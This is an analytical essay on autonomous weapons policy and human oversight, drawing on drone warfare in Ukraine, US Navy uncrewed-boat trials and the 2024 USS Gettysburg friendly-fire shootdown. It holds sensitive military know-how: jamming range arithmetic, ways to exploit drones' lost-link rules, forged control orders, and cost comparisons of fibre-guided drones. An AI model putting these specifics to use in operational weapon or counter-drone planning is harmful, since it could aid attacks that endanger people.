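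If an operator selects one tank and the attacking drone loses its link ten seconds before impact, the drone is allowed to continue because a person chose the target. If that tank disappears into a barn and the drone detects another, it is not allowed to switch. If the operator had selected a particular formation of five tanks, the drone could attack any of the five. But selecting "any tank of this model" would not satisfy the rule, because the 2023 definitions count a particular formation as a target group but not a type of tank.

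The 2023 version dropped the clause about lost communications, but much of its effect remains. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its designers did not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A drone built to choose its own targets when it loses its link has such a mode, so it would need the review unless one of the exemptions for defence applied. The same was presumably true in 2012, since a drone that violated the clause would not have qualified for the semi-autonomous exemption. The main change is that the directive no longer explicitly tells designers to plan for a broken link.

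Another rule partly fills the gap by requiring a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must break off. The directive leaves designers to decide whether it then circles, lands or flies home.

### The update due in 2026

In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The revision was due in September. On 16 September, Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force, so it is the latest version known.

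The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out parts of the existing policy. The directive requires any AI in weapons to follow a separate plan for responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the plan's 64 steps were incomplete in April 2026. In February the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts.

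### The argument that speed requires a veto

US officials argue that a supervisor who can stop a weapon may provide enough control, and that the speed of an attack can make it impossible to approve each shot. This reasoning underlies the exemption for defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, extends this reasoning. According to a passage quoted by Bloomberg, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include such guidelines.

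These officials think people still exercise judgement by testing the weapon, training its operators, setting its limits and deciding when to switch it on. The 2023 directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. It distinguishes this from reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference he could imagine AI choosing targets in the future. He said people would first need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

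The Pentagon's public statements are harder to reconcile with its rules. An official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Yet the directive allows supervised weapons to select and strike targets on their own, and the Phalanx gun has long done so without modern AI. The official's statement can be accurate if it covers only AI, or if a supervisor with a veto counts as "in the loop", but in either case it leaves unclear how much a person decides.

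The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles. When several missiles arrive together, there may be no time to approve each shot, and the defender doesn't choose when they arrive. The argument is weaker for an attack on a building or a parked vehicle, because the attacker can usually wait another minute. A mobile launcher about to drive away is a harder case, but an attacker who waits risks missing an opportunity rather than losing a ship.

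Some of the Pentagon's suppliers want firmer limits. The AI company Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its model and to label the company a supply chain risk.

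### Judging each attack, or limiting it in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC argues that this makes it hard to predict and limit the weapon's effects, and so to follow rules meant to protect civilians.

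The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed since 2021 that states limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time. The ICRC intends these limits to let a person make a judgement about a specific attack, even if the weapon chooses exactly when and what to strike.

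The larger the area a weapon searches and the longer it searches, the more vehicles it will encounter that it could mistake for its target. Suppose one such vehicle appears every hour in each ten square kilometres. On average, a weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for ten minutes will encounter a third of a vehicle, and one that searches 200 square kilometres for two and a half hours will encounter fifty. A commander using the first weapon can look at the area beforehand and have some idea of what is there, but a commander using the second relies almost entirely on the sensor.

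Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with those that target people. US delegates have resisted the word "control". During talks in March 2026 they reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations considered too weak. The wording affects what a commander must do, because a commander can exercise judgement once, when planning a mission, whereas control suggests being able to affect each attack.

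The ICRC's position and the 2023 directive overlap more than they appear to in the debate. A ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming objects, within a few kilometres and for a few minutes, comes close to meeting the ICRC's conditions. The directive also limits time and area, but those limits depend on the commander's intent. The ICRC wants binding law to set them, so that a commander could not choose a larger area.

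Limits like these would not prevent every error. A restriction on target types depends on the machine identifying targets correctly, and Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado as a missile.

### Blame for what nobody could stop

Other critics doubt that the supervisor's veto gives much control in practice. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. Her point applies even more strongly to a veto, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

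Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators received much of the blame, although the design of the plant and its control room had done a great deal to confuse them.

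The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 partly fits her description. The officer whom the Army inquiry wanted to reprimand had relied on a computer's false report, but he had also given the order that led to the launch. The Vincennes investigators recommended no punishment, so blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person.

It would be fairer to hold supervisors responsible only if they had the time, information and means to stop the weapon. The directive contains part of this test, since it defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon whose operator could never react in time should not qualify for the exemption. However, the definition concerns the weapon's design, and the directive does not set a minimum time for operators to react or a level of damage that counts as unacceptable.

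Investigators also need records. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers at the hearing to consider how autonomous a system is, but also what happens when it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. The 2023 directive requires auditable technology, but the Pentagon has lost some of its capacity to investigate harm. In May 2026 its inspector general found that staff working on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, and that funding for a civilian-harm database had ended.

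### A comparison with financial markets

In his writing on operational risk, Scharre compares autonomous weapons with the computers that trade shares. Trading firms also compete on speed, and their programs respond to each other faster than anyone can follow.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators traced the start to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts. The program set its selling speed by the volume of trading and ignored the price. When other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, volume rose, so the investor's program sold faster. In 14 seconds, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Other analysts dispute how much the large order mattered.

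Then the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The software had applied a condition that people wrote in advance, just as officers write standing rules for a missile defence, so nobody had to decide on the halt at that moment. But the halt covered only one market. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, a few to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

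The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Technicians had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an obsolete program that kept trading after it had filled them, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff were present and had the authority to stop it. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to make the same error.

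Knight is a good comparison for a supervised weapon. Its staff had a veto but did not understand what was going wrong, and their first attempt to intervene made things worse. An automatic cut-off at a set loss would have helped more than another person watching. The military equivalent would be a launcher that stops after a few shots and waits for a person to renew its permission.

The 2010 crash is more like a fight between two automated forces. Trading firms kept their programs secret, so nobody could test beforehand how the programs would interact. Armies also keep their systems secret, so one side's drones may first meet the other's defences in battle.

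The comparison fails on how the market recovered. Buyers and sellers used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once, but enemies share nothing like it. If a defender's launcher pauses after four shots and six missiles are arriving, the last two keep coming while the commander decides. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel bad trades.

Weapons are in one respect easier to contain than trading software. Knight's program made almost 1,500 trades a second, but a launcher carries a limited number of missiles, and each takes seconds or minutes to arrive. A faulty battery may run out of missiles before it does damage on the scale of a market crash, though this is less reassuring when one commander has hundreds of armed drones.

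The comparison supports strict limits on how much an attacking force can do before someone must renew its orders, because an attacker usually has time to pause. It supports such limits less strongly for missile defences. The nearest substitute for a shared exchange would be rules that rival states accept before a war begins.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed such rules since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start drafting. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

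UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nonetheless called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to begin negotiating a binding treaty immediately.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block them. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but they did not win consensus.

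The experts already have some agreed elements to work from, but they must still decide how to treat the defences that many countries rely on. A draft that the group's chair circulated in March 2026 described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. That description covers both a drone that hunts for vehicles and a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, even if a sailor is watching the gun and ready to switch it off.

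## Jamming and lost links since 2022

A remote supervisor's veto depends on a communications link, usually radio. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have worked constantly to break each other's links. When a drone loses its link, it follows a preprogrammed lost-link rule, which an enemy who learns it can exploit.

### Five ways to lose a link

A jammer transmits on the frequency that the drone receives on. Radio power falls with the square of the distance travelled, so if the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, and the drone is 8 km from the operator and 2 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal arrives (8 ÷ 2)² = 16 times as strong as the operator's. When the drone is 9.5 km from the operator and 0.5 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 361 times as strong. Armies often put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends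 to fail in the last part of an attack.

In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret, whose unit jams Russian drones, compares his work to drowning out a song with a more powerful speaker, or to playing another rapper at the same speed so that the listener cannot follow either.

Operators respond by changing frequency. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, Molloy reports that small attack drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023, but by 2025 were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that has to cover 900 megahertz instead of 20 has 1/45 as much power per megahertz. In the example above, its signal at 2 km would drop from 16 times the strength of the operator's to about a third of it. Some drones also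 change frequency repeatedly during the flight.

Obstacles can cut the link even without jamming. On flat ground, two antennas can reach each other up to a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. With the operator's antenna on a 9-metre mast and the drone at 100 metres, the range is 4.1 × (3 + 10), or about 53 km. If the drone descends to one metre, the range falls to about 16 km, and hills, trees and buildings reduce it much further. Molloy's interviewees describe radio-controlled drones losing their signal as soon as they enter a building.

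Too many vehicles can also overload a channel. An order that names a ready-made tactic needs only about ten bits, but the video an operator uses to check the result needs millions of bits a second. If each drone sends 4 megabits a second and the channel carries 20, five drones fill it, and a sixth worsens the video for all of them. The drones' transmissions can also interfere with each other. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), by Robert Tollast of the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that many people once thought this interference made it too difficult to launch several drones together from a ground robot or boat. Better software for managing the signals has changed this.

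The network can also go down, as it did for a group of US Navy boats in 2025, or the enemy can destroy the commander's post. Molloy's study calls the drone operator "Target #1" and advises keeping the ground station and antennas away from the operator, because the equipment's transmissions show the enemy where to aim. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes Russian drones systematically locating command posts, jammers and drone pilots. According to Forces News, a Russian unit called the Rubicon Centre specialises in such targets.

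This danger changes when one person controls several drones. Suppose ten drones are in the air and each control post has a 10% chance of being destroyed. With ten pilots, the enemy destroys one post on average, leaving one drone without a pilot. With two pilots controlling five drones each, the enemy destroys 0.2 posts on average, which still leaves an average of one drone without a pilot. Far fewer pilots die, but each destroyed post cuts off five drones at once. Richard Drake argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026) that small teams can also hide better because they work from protected positions and send out fewer signals. That seems right, though an enemy with fewer posts to find can search harder for each one.

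Another way to protect pilots is to move them far from the front. Molloy dates the first confirmed interceptions by remotely operated drones of this kind to 24 March 2026, and Ukraine's defence minister said the next month that pilots could work from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Distance makes the pilots safer, but their orders have to cross more networks, any of which can fail.

### Jamming in Ukraine, and the answers to it

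Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that jamming neutralises over half of Russian aerial targets. He has an obvious interest in the figure, and it includes jamming of satellite navigation, which is a separate signal from the command link. It also counts weapons that miss as well as those that lose control. It therefore doesn't show how many drones lost contact with their operators, but it suggests that jamming is one of Ukraine's main defences.

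One response to jamming is to send enough drones to absorb the losses. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy. Another is to replace the radio link with a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries orders and video. A Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian fibre-controlled drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied the technique a week later. In January 2026 their usual range was 15 to 25 km, and there have since been reports of 40 to 50 km.

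Jammers have no effect on a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and the pilot can keep control down a stairwell or in a basement. But the spool of cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the fibre, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

Cost has become another obstacle. The Kyiv Independent reported that a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350. Suppose a fibre drone costs $350 plus its spool, and nine in ten reach their target. Each drone that arrives used to cost ($350 + $300) ÷ 0.9, or about $720, and now costs about $3,170. Fibre used to be cheaper if fewer than about half of the radio drones got through, but now it is cheaper only if fewer than one in nine do.

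The third response is onboard guidance for the last stretch of the flight. Some of Russia's long-range Geran drones have cameras that let a pilot select a target on video. The drone's software then steers towards the target even if jamming cuts the link. If a jammer blocks the last 500 metres, the pilot of an attack drone flying at 60 km an hour loses control for only 30 seconds.

Software can also replace satellite navigation. Ukraine's military intelligence agency found a system called Susanin on a recent Geran drone. The system compares the ground below with stored pictures to keep the drone on its route.

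None of these advantages has lasted long. Secret told The Kyiv Independent that his unit can lose overnight the ability to bring down a type of drone when Russian engineers change its hardware or programming. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) describes a similar pace on the Ukrainian side, where frontline brigades and developers work by trial and error with short feedback loops.

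### One pilot and several drones

Fibre and onboard guidance help a drone reach its target, but they don't necessarily let one person direct more drones. Drake writes that cheap drones in Ukraine still normally have one operator each, and that most other armed forces use several people per drone.

*Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that lets one operator run a group of supply drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers by hand only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month.

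The ministry doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before, or how many drones one person controls. Its claim that the drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong. Flying without satellite navigation removes one signal that an enemy can jam, but the operator still needs a link to land the cargo.

Cargo flights suit one-person control because the demanding part is short and comes at a predictable time. If a drone flies alone for 20 minutes and needs two minutes of steering, the simple fan-out formula gives 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 drones. That works only if they arrive two minutes apart. If five drones take off 30 seconds apart, the fifth arrives two minutes after the first, but the pilot cannot steer it for another six minutes. It must wait near the front, using up its battery where the enemy can see it.

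Bombers are harder, because the operator also has to find and judge a target. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put one pilot in charge of all five bombers in a raid to save manpower.

In July 2026 RUSI judged that nobody had used drone swarms "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Press reports in 2025 described Ukrainian attacks in which drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another, but these groups of about three were too small to contradict RUSI's judgement. RUSI calls most current practice "single operator, multi-platform" control and says one person can now control 100 drones, whereas a 2007 study predicted a limit of five.

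RUSI calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, "swarm-like" because its 117 partly autonomous drones flew with autopilot and machine-vision software. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said on the day that there had been a corresponding number of operators. The raid showed that autopilots can support a large attack over a long distance, but not that one commander can direct 117 drones.

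### The US Navy's boat trials

The US Navy was trying to build fleets of uncrewed boats that a few people could direct, mainly for a possible conflict with China. In 2025 its tests off California had a series of link and software problems.

In April the Navy tested boats and flying drones together. Controlling them all used so much data that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, struggled to provide a solid connection. In *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, a Reuters investigation, Jeans (2026) quotes the Navy's safety report: "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load." The report also lists problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system.

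In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the failure, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints the passage. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that leaving the software uncorrected would create "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

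Accounts of the number of boats differ. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports more than a dozen. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's version, in which several boats needed a tow because of a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril reasonably argues that large trials are the right place to find such faults, but the boats had become a hazard to other vessels in the exercise.

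In July, according to Reuters, a boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another uncrewed boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the collision. Some weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

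A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. An order can therefore fail to reach the engine even when the command link to shore is working. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied autonomy software for the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

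Starlink went down on 18 August, according to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*. About two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour because their operators could not reach them. Starlink was a single point of failure for several boats built by different companies, meaning its loss stopped them all.

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would find it hard to destroy the network by shooting them down, but a fault in the shared system can affect all users at once. Suppose each of 24 boats has its own link, and each link fails independently 1% of the time. At any moment, an average of 0.24 boats are out of contact, and there is practically no chance of losing contact with all 24 together. If the boats share one link that fails 1% of the time, the average is the same, but the commander is out of contact with all 24 for about one hour in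 every hundred.

A second network would help if it failed independently of the first. Two independent links that each fail 1% of the time would both be down for one hour in 10,000. Independence is hard to get. In the April test, Starlink, the radios and the Viasat system all had problems. A slow radio is enough for a backup, which needs to carry only short orders such as "stop" or "return", not video. This is another advantage of agreeing on the meaning of signals beforehand.

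A network's owner can also cut off access. Jeans cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked unauthorised Russian receivers in the war zone, which hurt Russian attacks, according to heise online. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, still told Jeans that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage, because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. His argument is weaker for boats in a battle or a busy shipping lane than for boats that can drift safely for an hour.

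### What a unit does when it hears nothing

Since every link can fail, designers have to decide in advance what a unit does without one. There are five common rules:

| Lost-link rule | What it protects | What it risks | What an enemy gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The vehicle, and anyone it might have harmed | The mission; the vehicle may be short of fuel or fly back through danger | Clears the area without firing a shot, and may follow the vehicle to its crew |
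| Hold (hover, circle or idle) | The chance to resume quickly; prevents new attacks | Fuel, and collisions with others | A stationary target |
| Finish the plan | The mission, if the plan still fits | The situation may have changed, and nobody can call the vehicle back | Time to move the target or set a trap, while the commander cannot respond |
| Look for the link (climb, or go back to the last good signal) | The commander's control | Fuel, and exposure while climbing | Can push the vehicle back and forth |
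| Continue to attack | The strike | Nobody can stop a mistake | Very little from jamming, but it can use decoys |

Jamming can let an enemy control a drone's movements by triggering its pre-set response to a lost signal. Secret's unit found that some Russian drones, when jammed, turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. When his soldiers stop jamming, the drones move forward again, and the soldiers can repeat this until the drones run out of fuel. If a drone flies a kilometre a minute with 18 minutes of fuel left, and the unit alternates one minute of jamming with one minute of silence, the drone follows its rule correctly each time, making nine round trips over the same kilometre before it falls.

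A programmer could add a counter, so that after two failed attempts the drone goes home while it still has enough fuel. The enemy would then learn that jamming it three times sends it home. Giving drones in a group different rules, or changing the rules between flights, would make them harder to predict, but would also make it harder for their own commander to know where they all are.

His unit also sent false orders. One told the drone to reconnect to its operator, and the drone disconnected from its controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. A secret key shared by the drone and its operator protects against such forgeries. An extra digit that catches transmission errors does not, because a forger can calculate it too. If the operator's software uses the key to add a 32-bit code to each order, someone who guesses has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. The software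 also has to number the orders, or an enemy could record a real one and send it again later. These additions lengthen a 10-bit order to perhaps 60 bits, which is still tiny compared with video.

The best rule for a lost link depends on what the unit is doing. A reconnaissance drone can usually go home. Idling kept the Navy's boats from running off uncontrolled but left them in other vessels' way, so a boat would do better to move out of traffic before it stops. A cargo drone could keep to its last order, as Evan-Thomas did at Jutland, by finishing its route and waiting, if it can drop its load without an operator.

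A unit's rule for a lost link can also change during a mission. An attack drone might return if it loses the link on the way, and continue only if a person has already chosen its target. Gerans with cameras work roughly this way in the last stretch. RUSI notes that it is not technically difficult to make a group of drones reroute or return when it meets jamming.

### The pressure to remove the veto

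A person can veto a drone's action only while the link works, and jamming breaks the link. The drone must then either abort, which is what the side doing the jamming wants, or continue without supervision. Designers who want it to continue can still leave the decision to a person, but that person has to make it before the link is lost.

How much earlier the pilot must decide depends on how far the jamming reaches. If a drone flies at 60 km an hour and the jamming reaches 500 metres, the pilot decides 30 seconds before impact and can choose a particular truck. With 5 km of jamming, the pilot has to decide five minutes before impact, and the truck may be leaving when the drone arrives. With 20 km, the pilot has to decide 20 minutes before and can choose only an area and a type of vehicle, so the software has to select the target. The lost-communications clause in the 2012 US directive allowed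 the 500-metre case and ruled out the 20 km case, but an army can get from one to the other by adapting to slightly stronger jamming each time.

The shortage of soldiers is another reason to make drones more autonomous. If drones can choose their own targets, nobody has to watch each video feed or stay close enough to the front to keep a good signal. A radio specialist in Ukraine's military intelligence agency told The Kyiv Independent that he worries most about swarms in which each drone finds, chooses and strikes a target by itself. Such swarms do not appear to be in regular use yet. One of Molloy's interviewees said that manufacturers were working on fully autonomous drones to intercept other drones, but that "they are not there yet". Another said there were substantial legal barriers to letting drones choose and attack targets.

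As with missile defence, the case for removing the veto is strongest for those interceptors, partly because the incoming drone has nobody on board. A wrong choice could still bring down a friendly aircraft, but designers can make that unlikely by limiting height, speed and area. The case is much weaker for drones that hunt people and vehicles on the ground. Such a drone has to use its camera to distinguish a soldier from a civilian or from someone surrendering, and jamming cuts off the only person who might have noticed the difference.

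Both also face a practical objection. If a drone starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link, anyone who cuts the link can switch off human control. That could be an enemy, the drone's own side jamming something else, or a satellite company with a fault. If the Navy's two dozen boats had been armed and had followed this rule on 18 August 2025, an outage that nobody aimed at them would have turned them all into unsupervised weapons for almost an hour, and the operators could not have told them to stop.

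Armies also have alternatives, such as fibre, relay drones that pass the signal over hills, and frequencies the enemy isn't jamming. One of Molloy's interviewees said his side often sends a drone ahead to find and destroy the jammer, and the others follow. These methods take money and time, and none works everywhere. Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that a side whose drones keep turning back may lose soldiers while it waits for a better link.

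A compromise would be to let the drone continue after losing its link, but only for a set time and only towards a target that a person has chosen. A limit of 30 seconds would cover the last 500 metres in the example. If the enemy began jamming when the drone was 5 km from the target, the time would run out and the drone would turn back. The commander would lose that attack but could try again by another route or after someone had destroyed the jammer.

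## Friendly fire under missile and drone attack since 2024

Links also fail without jamming. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, had faults in the systems that identify friendly aircraft, and it shot down an American jet. Kuwaiti forces shot down three more US fighters in March 2026. Another went down near the Strait of Hormuz that December after a US aircraft mistakenly targeted it.

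After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board advised repairing electronic identification, sharing more data and setting up safe corridors. The Gettysburg case offers the best evidence of how well those lessons held, because it is the only one with a published investigation.

### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system of coded radio queries and automatic replies, should have protected friendly aircraft from Patriot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that Western systems change their codes over time, which makes it harder for an enemy to copy a reply. The current encrypted version, Mode 5, replaced Mode IV, which performed badly in 2003.

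A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but how strongly a missing reply suggests otherwise depends on how often the identification system fails.

Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles are in the sky. If IFF fails on one friendly aircraft in a hundred, an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft will not reply, so about one silent track in eleven is friendly. If it fails on one in four, five will not reply, and five silent tracks in seven are friendly. A crew that does not know its IFF has deteriorated will go on treating silent tracks as missiles when most of them are friendly aircraft.

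Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the safeguards on these ships in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The ship automatically queries a target before launching a missile, and its system will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply, even if the crew orders it to. But a group of ships under attack, as the Gettysburg's was, has orders to shoot down anything it cannot positively identify as friendly, so an aircraft whose reply goes missing is in danger.

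### The Gettysburg before the shots

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg took no part in planning the carrier's 21 December strikes on the Houthis, and its watch team did not understand their timing or how the jets would return.

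Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening in Greenwich time, three hours behind the Red Sea. The strike began at about 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, the group lost Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The switch surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

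The group faced a real threat and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Several problems overlapped as the jets came back. A new shift was taking over in the Gettysburg's combat information center. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before the shots. An E-2D, a radar plane watching the sky for the whole group, had trouble with its radar.

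The ship's IFF had also been failing on and off. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* list out-of-date replies on the screens, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match the tracks in another network. The sailors on watch did not know the system was faulty, and they believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The screens showed two returning F/A-18F Super Hornets as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles.

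### Two missiles and five minutes

The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. One of the Super Hornets had been refuelling other jets and was about to land. Its crew saw one of the missiles go up and thought it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before the missile struck.

The crew of the other jet saw the explosion, then a second launch. Their pilot used the afterburners to try to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Nobody was seriously hurt.

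At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the system had earlier identified as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising on the admiral's behalf, did not order a halt for almost five minutes. At 600 mph, a cruise missile would cover almost 50 miles in that time. Eyer thinks that either the admiral or the watch captain could have stopped the engagement with a single spoken order.

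Hodges decided to fire. The investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about their doubts and relying too much on the ship's technology.

The investigators concluded that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

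That shot is the clearest failure of command by negation, because silence from an admiral's staff who are confused or still checking has the same effect as approval. To prevent it, the group would have needed a different default for the minute after the radio call, such as a rule that any report of friendly fire stops all launches until somebody renews permission. This rule would pause the defence, and an enemy could exploit that by imitating the call.

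### What the crew could have known

Eyer wrote his account in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. In his version, one operator on the Gettysburg did receive a friendly reply from the jet, but the ship lost track of it when the helicopter's landing reduced radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice.

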